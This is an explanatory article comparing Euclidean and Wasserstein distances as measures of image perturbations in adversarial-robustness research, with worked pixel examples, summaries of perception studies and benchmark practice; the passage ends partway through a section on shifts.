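# Measuring image perturbations with Wasserstein distance instead of Euclidean distance

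## What does it mean to measure the size of a change to an image?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which perform many steps of arithmetic using parameters learned from labelled pictures. They can be accurate on ordinary pictures and still fail on pictures that someone has altered very slightly. Research on this weakness, known as adversarial robustness, often refers to "small" changes, but "small" has no definite meaning until we specify how to measure a change.

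The usual measure, Euclidean distance, compares two images pixel by pixel. Wasserstein distance, also called earth mover's distance, treats brightness as a material spread over the image. It is the least work needed to rearrange the material in one image to match the other. The two measures often rank two changes differently by size.

### Images, classifiers and perturbations

A greyscale image is a list of numbers, one for each pixel, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A colour image has three numbers per pixel. The colour images in CIFAR-10, a standard test collection with ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels, so each is a list of 3,072 numbers. A classifier uses this list to compute a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score.

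A perturbation is the difference between an original image and its altered version. An adversarial example is an altered image whose perturbation was chosen to make a classifier get it wrong. Wong, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) point out in *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* that researchers commonly describe such examples as indistinguishable from normal ones. But nobody can program "indistinguishable", so formal work instead uses a perturbation set, which contains all altered versions of an image that count as small changes. This set is nearly always a ball, meaning every image within a chosen distance (the radius) of the original.

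An attack searches the ball for an image that the classifier gets wrong. The most common method is projected gradient descent, which uses the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse. The attacker computes how the loss depends on each pixel and moves the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leads out of the ball, the attacker replaces the result with the nearest image inside it, which is called projection. The attacker then repeats the process. Adversarial accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier still gets right under a given attack at a given radius.

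Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. For every training image the attack first finds a damaging version, and the training step then adjusts the parameters on that version instead of the clean one. Written out, the aim is to choose parameters θ that minimise

average over training pairs (x, y) of [ max over x′ in B(x, ε) of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, f_θ the classifier, L the loss and B(x, ε) the ball of radius ε around x. The distance enters this formula only through B, but it matters a great deal there. Another distance gives another attack and another trained classifier, and it changes what the word "robust" means in any result.

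### Pixel norms

Take two images x and z with n pixels each. A pixel norm is a distance that depends only on the pixel-by-pixel differences x₁ − z₁, x₂ − z₂ and so on. Two of them dominate the literature:

- Euclidean distance, or the 2-norm: √((x₁ − z₁)² + … + (xₙ − zₙ)²)
- the infinity-norm: the largest of |x₁ − z₁|, …, |xₙ − zₙ|

The infinity-norm is the original choice for adversarial examples and models a little noise on every pixel. With a radius of 2/255, for instance, all pixels may change at once, each by up to two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Euclidean distance allows a larger change at one pixel if the others change less.

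Neither formula contains the position of a pixel. Shuffle the pixels of both images in the same way and every pixel norm between them stays exactly what it was. Rubner, Tomasi and Guibas (2000), in *The Earth Mover's Distance as a Metric for Image Retrieval*, put the point well for histograms, which are tables of how much of an image falls into each of several bins. A bin-by-bin comparison amounts to an all-or-nothing notion of nearness, in which two features either share a bin and count as identical or fall into different bins and count as unrelated. For a pixel norm the bins are the pixels, so brightness that has moved one pixel is as misplaced as brightness that has crossed the picture. (This is where the conflict with human judgement starts.)

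### Wasserstein distance

Wasserstein distance treats the same list of numbers as amounts of mass. Each pixel holds mass equal to its brightness, so the total mass of an image is the sum of its pixel values. Lager, Mordant and Moscovich (2025) represent images this way in *Quantifying the noise sensitivity of the Wasserstein metric for images*, with a point mass at every pixel of the grid in proportion to the pixel's value.

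Suppose that x and z have the same total mass. A transport plan is a table Π with n rows and n columns, whose entry Πᵢⱼ is the amount of mass that goes from pixel i of the first image to pixel j of the second. No entry may be negative. Row i must add up to xᵢ, since all the mass at pixel i has to go somewhere (it may stay where it is). Column j must add up to zⱼ, because the second image needs exactly that much there. A second table C holds the ground costs, with Cᵢⱼ the cost of moving one unit of mass from pixel i to pixel j. The Wasserstein distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

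W(x, z) = min over Π of Σᵢ Σⱼ Πᵢⱼ Cᵢⱼ, with row sums x and column sums z

Most pairs of images have many possible transport plans, and the Wasserstein distance uses the plan with the smallest total of mass times distance moved. Take a row of four pixels with half the mass at each end, (0.5, 0, 0, 0.5), and move it to the two middle pixels, (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0). If each half goes to its nearer neighbour, the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If the two halves cross over, each travels two pixels and the total is 2. The Wasserstein distance is therefore 1. Finding the best plan is easy here, but the table describing a plan has n² entries for n pixels, so the distance is slow to compute for real images.

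The two standard Wasserstein distances, W1 and W2, use different ground costs. *Quantization-based Bounds on the Wasserstein Metric* (2025) gives the general definition, in which the ground cost is the distance between pixels raised to the power p, and W_p is the p-th root of the minimal cost. W1 therefore uses plain distance on the pixel grid, while W2 uses squared distance and takes the square root of the minimal cost. Squaring the distance favours many short moves over a few long ones. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) can be turned into (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) by moving both halves of the brightness one pixel each, or by moving only the first half, by two pixels. Under W1, both plans cost 1. Under squared distance, the first costs 1 and the second costs 2, so only the first is optimal.

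Both are distances in the strict mathematical sense. In *Computational Optimal Transport*, Peyré and Cuturi (2018) list the properties that W_p satisfies: it is symmetric, it is zero only when the two distributions coincide, and the distance between two distributions is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. They also explain that W_p "lifts" a distance between places to a distance between distributions over those places. For images, the places are pixels, and C encodes the geometry of the pixel grid.

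Wasserstein distance requires the two images to have equal total mass, so Wong and colleagues scale every image so that its pixels add up to 1. An image and a copy at half the brightness are then at distance zero, although the Euclidean distance between the originals can be large. Rubner and colleagues instead allow unequal masses by matching the smaller mass to part of the larger one and dividing the transport cost by the amount moved. This is useful for finding part of one picture in another, but the result is no longer a true distance. "Unbalanced" versions of the problem also allow unequal masses, but they have extra parameters to set.

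Negative pixel values need separate handling. They occur in some scientific images and whenever someone adds noise to dark pixels. Lager and colleagues use a 2012 construction by Mainini that adds the negative part of each image, with its sign flipped, to the positive part of the other, then compares the two sums. With p = 1 the result is still a proper distance, but for larger p the triangle inequality fails.

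### A row of four pixels

A simple example is a row of four pixels with all the brightness in the first, (1, 0, 0, 0). The table gives its distance to four altered versions. Every version has a total brightness of 1, and neighbouring pixels are one unit apart.

| Altered image | What happened | Euclidean | Infinity-norm | W1 | W2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0, 0) | all mass moves one pixel | 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
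| (0, 0, 0, 1) | all mass moves three pixels | 1.41 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) | mass smears over the row | 0.69 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.67 |
| (0.7, 0, 0, 0.3) | 30% of the mass jumps to the far end | 0.42 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.64 |

In both moves, one pixel falls from 1 to 0 and another rises from 0 to 1, so the Euclidean distance is √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 however far the brightness moves. W1 is the distance it moves, which is 1 or 3.

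For the smear, the differences are 0.6 at the first pixel and 0.2 at each of the other three, so the Euclidean distance is √(0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.69. The only possible transport plan keeps 0.4 in place and sends 0.2 to each of the other three pixels, so W1 is 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.2. The smear is therefore about half as large as the one-pixel move by Euclidean distance, but larger by W1.

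In one dimension, W1 is easy to check because it equals the sum of the absolute differences between the running totals. Rubner and colleagues list this sum among the older histogram measures. The running totals are 1, 1, 1, 1 for the original and 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 for the smear, so the differences are 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which add up to 1.2. This method does not carry over to two-dimensional images, because pixels on a grid have no single natural order.

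The last row of the table shows how W1 and W2 differ. Under W1, sending 30% of the mass to the far end is a slightly smaller change than moving everything by one pixel (0.9 against 1). Under W2 it is clearly larger (1.64 against 1), because W2 squares the distances and so gives long moves more weight. The term "the Wasserstein distance" is therefore ambiguous unless the version is specified, and results for one version need not hold for the other.

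Numbers in different columns aren't comparable, because Euclidean distance is in units of brightness and W1 is in units of brightness times pixels. Only the order within a column is meaningful. For images with a total mass of 1, W1 is the average distance that a unit of brightness travels. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.1, which Wong and colleagues use on CIFAR-10, therefore contains every image made by moving 10% of the mass by one pixel, or 1% of it by ten.

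The same paper compares Wasserstein distance with the infinity-norm on an image of six pixels. Shifting the image one pixel to the right is a small change in Wasserstein distance, since all the mass moves only one pixel, but a maximal one in the infinity-norm. Turning every pixel somewhat greyer is a small change in the infinity-norm but a large one in Wasserstein distance, because mass from the left of the image has to travel halfway across to the right. Neither ball contains the other, so switching between them rules out some perturbations and allows new ones. These calculations can't show whether people would rank the smear and the shift as W1 does, which is an empirical question.

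### From pebbles to adversarial examples

Rubner and colleagues trace the underlying problem to Gaspard Monge in 1781, and to a 1941 formulation by Hitchcock in which suppliers ship goods to consumers at the least total cost. It came to image analysis in the 1980s. In *A distance metric for multidimensional histograms*, Werman, Peleg and Rosenfeld (1985) split two histograms into units and paired each unit of one with a unit of the other. They defined the "match distance" as the smallest total distance between paired units that any pairing can give.

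Peleg, Werman and Rom (1989), in *A Unified Approach to the Change of Resolution*, applied the idea to images themselves. In their model every pixel holds N pebbles, and a pixel with grey level g has g white ones and N − g black ones. Two images with equal sums of grey levels contain the same number of white pebbles, so one can pair the white pebbles of one image with those of the other and measure the distance between each pair. Peleg, Werman and Rom combine these distances in three ways, taking their sum, the sum of their squares or their maximum. Apart from scaling, the first two correspond to W1 and to the square of W2.

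Peleg and colleagues compare three pictures, each a three-by-three grid of pixels with a line of three white pixels through the centre. The first line runs along the grid, the second runs diagonally, and the third is perpendicular to the first. By ordinary vector distance, all three pictures are equally far apart, since any two differ in four pixels. The match distance from the first line to the diagonal is 4, and from the first line to the perpendicular one it is 4√2, about 5.7. (These figures count each move twice, because a black pixel moves back to fill the gap left by the white one.) Peleg and colleagues thought match distance was closer to our intuitive notion of distance between pictures, but they did no experiment with viewers. Their aim was to trade spatial resolution against grey levels when shrinking a picture. They also warned that the measure required a great deal of computation.

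The name "earth mover's distance" comes from Rubner and colleagues, who credit Stolfi with suggesting it. They picture one distribution as heaps of earth and the other as holes, and the distance is the least work needed to fill the holes. Their paper made the measure popular. Peleg's pebbles move across the image plane, but Rubner and colleagues wanted to search a collection of photographs for pictures with similar colours or textures, so they moved mass through colour space, where psychologists had already worked out which distances people perceive. They summarised each photograph as a handful of colour clusters (8.8 on average), which made the computation fast enough for searching.

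In one test, Rubner and colleagues drew 16 small random samples of pixels from each of 94 images and used each measure to find the samples that came from the same image. Earth mover's distance did best, even when it used summaries of 8 clusters and the other measures used histograms of 128 bins. But in searches for brown horses in green fields, two bin-by-bin measures beat it when all the measures used the same coarse histograms. A photograph and a scrambled copy of it have the same distribution of colours, so success at matching colour distributions is weak evidence about a distance that moves brightness between pixels. For searches in which layout matters, they also tried a version that adds each pixel's position to its colour.

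Wong and colleagues applied Wasserstein distance to adversarial examples in 2019. They objected that nearly all work on attacks and defences had used pixel norms. Others had tried rotations and translations, but those are only a few specific transformations, and Wong and colleagues wanted a perturbation set as general as a norm ball with a different geometry. In their experiments, they weight the mass moved between two pixels by the straight-line distance on the grid, so their distance is W1. In colour images, mass moves only within its own colour channel. They described the Wasserstein ball as one example of a structured perturbation set, and did not claim that it captures every reasonable small change.

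Lager and colleagues report that researchers outside the robustness field also increasingly use Wasserstein distances to score how similar images are, notably in cryo-electron microscopy. This technique reconstructs the shapes of molecules from extremely noisy pictures.

### Distance between images and distance between datasets

A search for "Wasserstein" and "adversarial training" mostly turns up a different line of work, in which Wasserstein distance measures how far apart two *datasets* are. There, the units of mass are whole images, and moving a unit means replacing one image with another.

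The use of Wasserstein distance between data distributions in adversarial training goes back to *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* by Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), and to work by Staib and Jegelka from the same year. Sinha and colleagues put a Wasserstein ball around the distribution that produces the training data, then look for parameters that keep the average loss low under the worst distribution in the ball. Statisticians call this distributionally robust optimisation. The exact problem is intractable for deep networks, so they solve a relaxed version. For each training image, the method searches for the altered image that maximises the loss minus γ times the size of the change, where γ is a fixed penalty. The size of the change is typically measured by the square of a pixel norm.

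The result depends on that last choice. Suppose the dataset consists of the single image (1, 0, 0, 0). With squared Euclidean distance as the cost, the cost of replacing it is 2 for (0, 1, 0, 0), 2 for (0, 0, 0, 1), and 0.48 for the smear, which is the Euclidean ranking again. A dataset-level Wasserstein ball of this kind therefore ignores how far brightness has moved within the image. Wong and colleagues noted the distinction and called the earlier work relevant but orthogonal to theirs.

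The dataset-level distance lets an attacker spread a budget over many images. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (Bai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes its attacks with two indices, one for flexibility across images and one for flexibility across pixels. If the first index is infinite, every image has the same limit, and the attack is the ordinary one within a norm ball. If it is finite, the limit applies to a kind of average over the images. The attacker can then make very small changes to images that the classifier already almost gets wrong, and larger changes to images that are harder to attack.

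In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) present a method for fine-tuning networks that are already robust to ordinary attacks. The method measures the distance between datasets with W2 and the distance between images with the infinity-norm. In *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) let an attack divide the weight of one image among several altered copies. They also measure the distance between images with a pixel norm.

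One could in principle use W1 between images as the cost inside a distance between datasets. But the guarantees of Sinha and colleagues would not carry over as they stand, because they require a cost that curves upward like a squared norm, while W1 grows linearly as a perturbation gets larger.

A third use of the name concerns collections of images, with no classifier involved. *MSW* (Haouchat, Ducotterd et al., 2026) proposes a Wasserstein distance that "operates in pixel space" and tests whether two sets of images differ, rather than measuring the distance between two individual images. It runs a fixed bank of filters over the images, pools the responses from all positions and compares the resulting one-dimensional distributions. The quickest way to tell which distance a paper uses is to check the ground cost, which is between two pixel positions in papers that measure changes to an image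 and between two whole images in dataset-level work.

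## Why does Euclidean pixel distance disagree with human judgement?

Euclidean distance adds up how much each pixel changes and ignores where the changes are. People recognise a picture by the arrangement of its edges, strokes and surfaces, so Euclidean distance can overstate or understate the change they see. A small shift or rotation keeps the arrangement but changes most of the pixels, so the distance is large although people hardly notice the change. Erasing one stroke of a handwritten digit changes few pixels, so the distance is small even if the result looks like a different digit.

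### The shuffling argument

Shuffling the pixels of two portraits in the same way makes both look like television static but leaves the Euclidean distance between them unchanged. The distance therefore cannot depend on faces, edges or which pixels are neighbours.

Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, turned this argument into pictures. Mean squared error is the squared Euclidean distance divided by the number of pixels, so it ranks changes to an image in the same order as Euclidean distance does. Wang and Bovik took a photograph and a copy with random noise added. They sorted the photograph's pixels by brightness and then applied the same reordering to the noisy copy. The error between the two sorted pictures equals the error between the two originals, but the noise is far more conspicuous in the sorted pair. (A picture sorted by brightness is smooth, so the noise has no texture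 to hide in.)

Besides position, Euclidean distance ignores the sign of each pixel's change and the image content around it. Suppose that every pixel of a photograph changes by 20 of the 256 grey levels. If all the changes are upward, the picture gets slightly brighter. If the direction of each change is random, grain covers the picture. The mean squared error is 20² = 400 in both cases, because squaring removes the sign. Wang and Bovik also show that noise of equal strength everywhere looks severe on a smooth face but is almost invisible in patterned areas. A distance that takes account of position does not necessarily fix either problem.

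### Both errors in one digit

A calculator-style 8, drawn in white strokes one pixel wide on a black background, five pixels across and nine high, has 27 white pixels. Moving the whole digit one pixel to the right turns 15 pixels off and 15 on, so the Euclidean distance is √30 ≈ 5.5. Erasing the lower left stroke changes only three pixels, a distance of √3 ≈ 1.7, but turns the 8 into a 9. By Euclidean distance, the shift is about three times as large as the change from 8 to 9. The infinity-norm is 1 for both changes.

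The first error arises because shifting an image by one pixel changes each pixel by the difference in brightness between it and its neighbour. The Euclidean distance is therefore large when the image has many edges and fine detail, and near zero when it is blurred. The distance also rises quickly towards its maximum. Moving the 8 by ten pixels, so that the old and new positions no longer overlap, gives a distance of √54 ≈ 7.3, and moving it by one pixel already gives three quarters of that.

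Euclidean distance also disagrees with human judgement on photographs. Wang and Bovik altered a portrait of Einstein in eleven ways. They adjusted six of the changes to have nearly the same mean squared error, between 306 and 313. Two of these, a change of brightness and a stretch of contrast, leave the picture looking fine, while the other four, blur, heavy compression and two sorts of noise, do obvious damage. The remaining five changes were two slight shifts, two slight rotations and a slight zoom, which hardly affect how good the portrait looks. Yet they have larger errors than all the damaged versions: 577 and 590 for the rotations, 694 for the zoom, and 871 and 873 for the shifts. Wang and Bovik didn't test these judgements with viewers and leave readers to compare the pictures themselves, but the differences are plain enough that this matters little.

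The same portraits show that taking neighbouring pixels into account solves only part of the problem. The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang and Bovik helped to develop, compares small patches of the two images by their average brightness, contrast and pattern, and gives 1 for identical images. It correctly rates the brightened portrait (0.99) above the blurred one (0.64). But it compares patches at the same position, so it gives the shifted portraits the lowest score, 0.40. To agree with people about shifts, a measure must also allow the content of an image to move. Wang and Bovik describe a variant of SSIM that tolerates some movement and scores the shifted portraits at 0.93. They tested it by matching 2,430 shifted, scaled, rotated and blurred digits to the most similar of ten templates. The match was wrong for 2.3% of the digits with this variant and for 40.4% with mean squared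 error.

A slight rotation and shift can move an image much farther in Euclidean distance than the radii used in robustness research. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) report the distances for two colour photographs of CIFAR-10 size, a dog and a horse, each slightly rotated and shifted. Both are at least 15.8 from their originals, where the largest possible distance is 55.4. The standard Euclidean radius for CIFAR-10 is 0.5, so both distances are more than thirty times the limit for a small change.

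The opposite error, a small Euclidean distance for an obvious change, is just as easy to find. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in a photograph from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The Euclidean distance between the two images was 19. Random noise of the same size, spread over the whole photograph, is imperceptible. A classifier that ignores every change of size 19 would also ignore the pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues point out that this problem will arise in any collection with small objects, because covering one takes few pixels.

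Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for close pairs of different digits in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. One pair, a 7 and a 9, is only 3.2 apart in Euclidean distance. Such pairs were closer together in Euclidean distance than a digit and a noisy copy of itself. Goodfellow used this to argue for the infinity-norm, which allows a lot of faint noise but no large change at any pixel, but conceded that uniform noise is an example that makes the other norms look bad. The infinity-norm does not solve the problem of the shifted 8, however, and changes that are small under this norm can also mislead people.

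### Testing people on images of equal norm

Sharif and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether a small pixel norm guarantees that two images look alike. They reasoned that if separate groups of people give different labels to an original and its altered version, the two cannot be perceptually similar. They recruited 399 participants for three studies, one each for the Euclidean norm, the infinity-norm and the "0-norm", which counts the pixels that differ. Each participant chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images.

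In one study, one group saw unaltered images, and another saw ordinary adversarial examples, made to fool a classifier but not people. A third group saw images that were within about the same distance of the originals but designed to mislead people too. The table shows how often participants chose the correct label.

| Norm and size of the change | Unaltered | Made to fool the classifier | Made to mislead people too |
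|---|---|---|---|
| 0-norm, just under 5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| Euclidean, 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| infinity-norm, 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

For the digits, a member of the team edited 75 images by hand until they looked like something else. The Euclidean study is better controlled, because the same algorithm produced both sets of altered images at exactly the same distance. Only the starting point differed, with a high SSIM to the original in one set and a low SSIM in the other. Changing the starting point moved accuracy from 89% to 57%, so the norm alone is a poor measure of how a perturbation looks.

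But the radii were much larger than usual. A Euclidean distance of 6 is twelve times the standard radius of 0.5, and 0.1 in the infinity-norm is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose 6 by trial because they found no published upper limit for an imperceptible Euclidean change. They also accept that it may be impossible to fool people at smaller radii. Their results therefore do not show that the balls in today's benchmarks contain images that mislead people. Choosing a label is also a coarse test of similarity, since someone can notice obvious damage and still name the object correctly. Experiments on just-noticeable differences are more sensitive because they test whether people can see any change at all.

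Tramèr and colleagues found a case where the radius was too large. For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched for an image of a different class within a given infinity-norm distance, and 40 people labelled the results. People agreed on a new label for 21% of the images at a radius of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers altered digits by hand at radius 0.4, people agreed on a new label for 88%.

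They then tested a classifier certified at the same radius. For 87% of the test images, the certificate proved that no perturbation within the radius would change the classifier's answer. The classifier agreed with people on only 63% of the program's altered digits and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the wrong behaviour when the radius is too large, because the classifier keeps answering "3" after the picture has become a 5.

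### Do rotations and shifts fool classifiers?

The first kind of error matters because classifiers cope poorly with shifts and rotations, as Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) found in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. They rotated each test image by up to 30 degrees and shifted it by up to about 10% of its size, which is 3 pixels for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They tried 775 combinations (31 angles and 25 shifts) per image and counted the image as correctly classified only if the classifier got every one right. Accuracy fell from 99% to 26% on MNIST, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet.

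People notice a rotation of 30 degrees, so the attack as a whole is not invisible, but it does leave the object recognisable, which is a weaker requirement. The shifts are harder to notice, and with shifts alone accuracy was 90% on MNIST, 66% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on ImageNet. The rotations therefore caused much of the drop in accuracy, but on photographs a shift of a few pixels was enough to cause many errors. To check whether the classifiers failed only because parts of the image were cut off at the border, Engstrom and colleagues padded the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images with black so that nothing was lost, then retrained. Accuracy still fell to 7% and 15%.

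They then compared several ways of training. The table shows accuracy under the full attack.

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26% | 3% | 31% |
| Against infinity-norm perturbations | 1% | 6% | – |
| With random rotations and shifts | 96% | 59% | 33% |
| With the worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 97% | 69% | 53% |

Training against pixel-norm perturbations did not help. On MNIST it made accuracy much worse, with a fall from 90% to 34% even under shifts alone. On CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy by three points under the full attack but lowered it by seven under shifts alone and by twelve on unaltered images. When Engstrom and colleagues combined infinity-norm perturbations with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, as one would expect if the two weaknesses are largely independent. Training on rotations and shifts themselves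 did help, but it only covers changes someone has listed in advance. Wong and colleagues hoped to avoid that limitation with a more general distance.

Adversarial training with a pixel norm doesn't make classifiers sort images as people do, either. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested four ImageNet classifiers adversarially trained with an infinity-norm radius of 4/255. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four confidently disagreed, with one answering, say, "lion" and the other "race car". They then had 60 participants choose between the two labels. Each classifier matched the participants' choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the pictures made to put it in disagreement with another classifier. The majority view of the other participants matched those choices at least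 85% of the time.

The first of those figures is less damning than it looks. Two classifiers take opposite sides on every picture, so one of them is bound to be wrong, and their average has to be 50%. A better test is the performance of 17 other robust classifiers that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time on average, and participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The gap is smaller but real. (Reznik and colleagues also cite evidence that adversarial training brings networks closer to biological vision in other respects.)

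### Why researchers keep pixel norms

Most researchers who use pixel norms know about these problems, and the first reason they give for using the norms anyway is convenience. Projection onto a pixel-norm ball of radius ε takes one line of code. For the infinity-norm, the attacker reduces any pixel change larger than ε to ε. For Euclidean distance, the attacker scales any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε. A Wasserstein ball has no such formula, so projecting onto it requires solving an optimisation problem over transport plans.

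Gradient search also works well inside norm balls, but it can work less well on other perturbation sets. Engstrom and colleagues attacked the standard CIFAR-10 classifier with rotations and shifts. Its accuracy was still 63% after 200 gradient steps but fell to 3% when they tried all the combinations, so anyone who relied on the gradient attack would have badly overestimated the classifier's robustness.

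Another argument for pixel norms is that they make results comparable. Many published defences against adversarial examples turned out not to work, because their inventors had tested them with attacks that were too weak. In response, *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced a public leaderboard that tests every classifier with the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, at the same radius. Such a ranking needs a perturbation set that everyone can compute and an attack that everyone trusts, and both exist for pixel norms. Wang and Bovik describe the same habit in image processing, where people report mean squared error partly because earlier papers did. They say this saves effort but also keeps the measure in use.

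But two attacks with equal norms are not necessarily equivalent. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks*, give an example of two images, altered by different attacks, that are nearly equal in all four common pixel norms. Two programs for detecting adversarial examples both caught one image and missed the other.

The most substantial argument for studying the pixel-norm setting is that robustness to small pixel-norm changes is, as Croce and colleagues put it, "a necessary but not sufficient notion of robustness". Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain why in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They agree that the setting is highly limited and does not match real threats, but they consider it almost certain that a classifier that fails there will also fail in more realistic settings, so the well-defined problem is worth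 solving first.

This is compatible with Sharif and colleagues' finding that a small pixel norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. Croce and colleagues say that resisting small pixel changes is necessary for a classifier to be robust. Both claims can hold as long as the radius is so small that no image in the ball changes its class, and Croce and colleagues say that researchers choose the standard radii with that in mind.

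The argument is convincing for a realistic attacker, who can surely make tiny pixel changes among other things. It is weaker for other perturbation sets. Infinity-norm and Wasserstein balls only partly overlap, so a classifier that fails in one need not fail in the other. Tramèr and colleagues add that pixel-norm robustness can do harm even at modest radii. In their MNIST experiments, classifiers trained at infinity-norm radii below 0.1 agreed with people about the altered digits less often than an undefended classifier did. They chose MNIST because no other dataset had strongly robust classifiers to test, but it is unusually simple, so it is unclear how far the result carries over to photographs.

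Tramèr and colleagues also prove that building an "aligned" distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. A distance is aligned if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class, with people deciding the classes. Anyone who had such a distance could classify a new image perfectly by giving it the label of the nearest labelled example. No simple formula will give an aligned distance, whether it is a pixel norm or a Wasserstein distance, so it is more realistic to ask whether one of them makes fewer or less serious errors than the other.

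Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, objects to the search for a measure of imperceptible change. Someone who alters a traffic sign to mislead a self-driving car does not need to hide the change, because often nobody is checking. Borji wants classifiers that also withstand visible changes, such as rotation, blur and shadow. A better distance would not answer that objection, although a perturbation set that includes small shifts would partly address it.

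Benchmarks still largely measure perturbations with pixel-based distances. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed all 186 adversarially trained classifiers in four RobustBench rankings. Three of the rankings, with 166 of the classifiers, use the infinity-norm, at a radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 for ImageNet. The fourth, with 20 classifiers, uses Euclidean distance at a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. The most robust classifier in the CIFAR-10 infinity-norm ranking correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% under attack.

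Other recent work follows the same pattern. Reznik and colleagues took their additional classifiers from the February 2025 ImageNet infinity-norm ranking. *Auto-ART* (2026) uses the top ten of the March 2026 CIFAR-10 infinity-norm ranking, and *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) extends the evaluation only to other pixel norms. RobustBench separately ranks models by their average accuracy under common corruptions such as noise and blur, without an attacker. None of these rankings uses Wasserstein distance, although Croce and colleagues listed it in 2020 among the alternatives that researchers were developing to match human perception more closely.

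## How does Wasserstein distance respond to shifts, rotations, blur and noise?

In this section, every image has a total mass of 1 when the distance is W1 or W2, and keeps its ordinary pixel values when the distance is Euclidean. If an image shifts by s pixels and nothing leaves the frame, W1 and W2 are both exactly s, whereas the Euclidean distance depends on the picture and stops growing once the shift is large enough. The Wasserstein distances for rotations and blur are harder to calculate, but they still reflect how far the brightness moves. The rule for shifts is less useful for photographs than for white digits on black, because a photograph fills the whole frame and a shift pushes part of it out.

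### Shifts

The proof for shifts has two halves:

- **The cost is at most s.** One possible transport plan moves every unit of mass s pixels in the direction of the shift. Its cost is s under W1. Under W2 it is the square root of s², which is also s. The cheapest plan can't cost more than this one.
- **The cost is at least s.** The centre of mass is the average position of an image's brightness, and a shift moves it by s pixels. Under any plan, the displacements of all the units must average out to that movement. Some units may go farther and others may stay put, but the average distance travelled is never shorter than the average displacement. W1 is therefore at least s. So is W2, because an average of squares is never less than the square of the average.

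*Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) gives the general result that the distance between two centres of mass is a lower bound on every W_p, so the bound holds even when one image isn't a shifted copy of the other.

For W2 there is also an exact identity:

W2(x, z)² = |m_x − m_z|² + W2(x₀, z₀)²

Here m_x and m_z are the centres of mass, and x₀ and z₀ are the two images shifted so that their centres coincide. Hamm and Korzeniowski (2023), in *On Wasserstein distances for affine transformations of random vectors*, give a short proof that splits the displacement of each unit of mass into the movement of the centre and a remainder. The remainders average to zero, so the cross term disappears when we square and average the displacements. The mean squared displacement of every transport plan is therefore the squared movement of the centre plus a term that involves only the centred images.

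In the four-pixel example, smearing (1, 0, 0, 0) into (0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) gives a squared W2 distance of 2.8. The centre of mass moves 1.2 pixels, which contributes 1.2² = 1.44, and the remaining 1.36 comes from the spreading. In a pure shift, this remainder is zero.

W1 does not split up like this. *Relative Translation Invariant Wasserstein Distance* (2024) points out that for orders other than 2, matching the centres of two distributions may not be the best way to line them up. For example, the images (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0.7, 0, 0, 0.3) have centres 0.9 pixels apart. Sliding the first image by 0.9 pixels to match the centres would raise W1 from 0.9 to 1.26, because 70% of the mass was already in the right place.

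The corresponding formula for Euclidean distance, again with nothing leaving the frame, is

‖x − z‖² = 2 Σ xᵢ² − 2 Σ xᵢzᵢ

The first sum is the energy of the image and the second is its overlap with the shifted copy. As the copy moves away, the overlap shrinks, and once it reaches zero the Euclidean distance stays at √(2 × energy). The table shows this for a white bar three pixels wide on a black row.

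| Shift in pixels | Overlap | Euclidean | W1 and W2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.45 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.45 | 10 |

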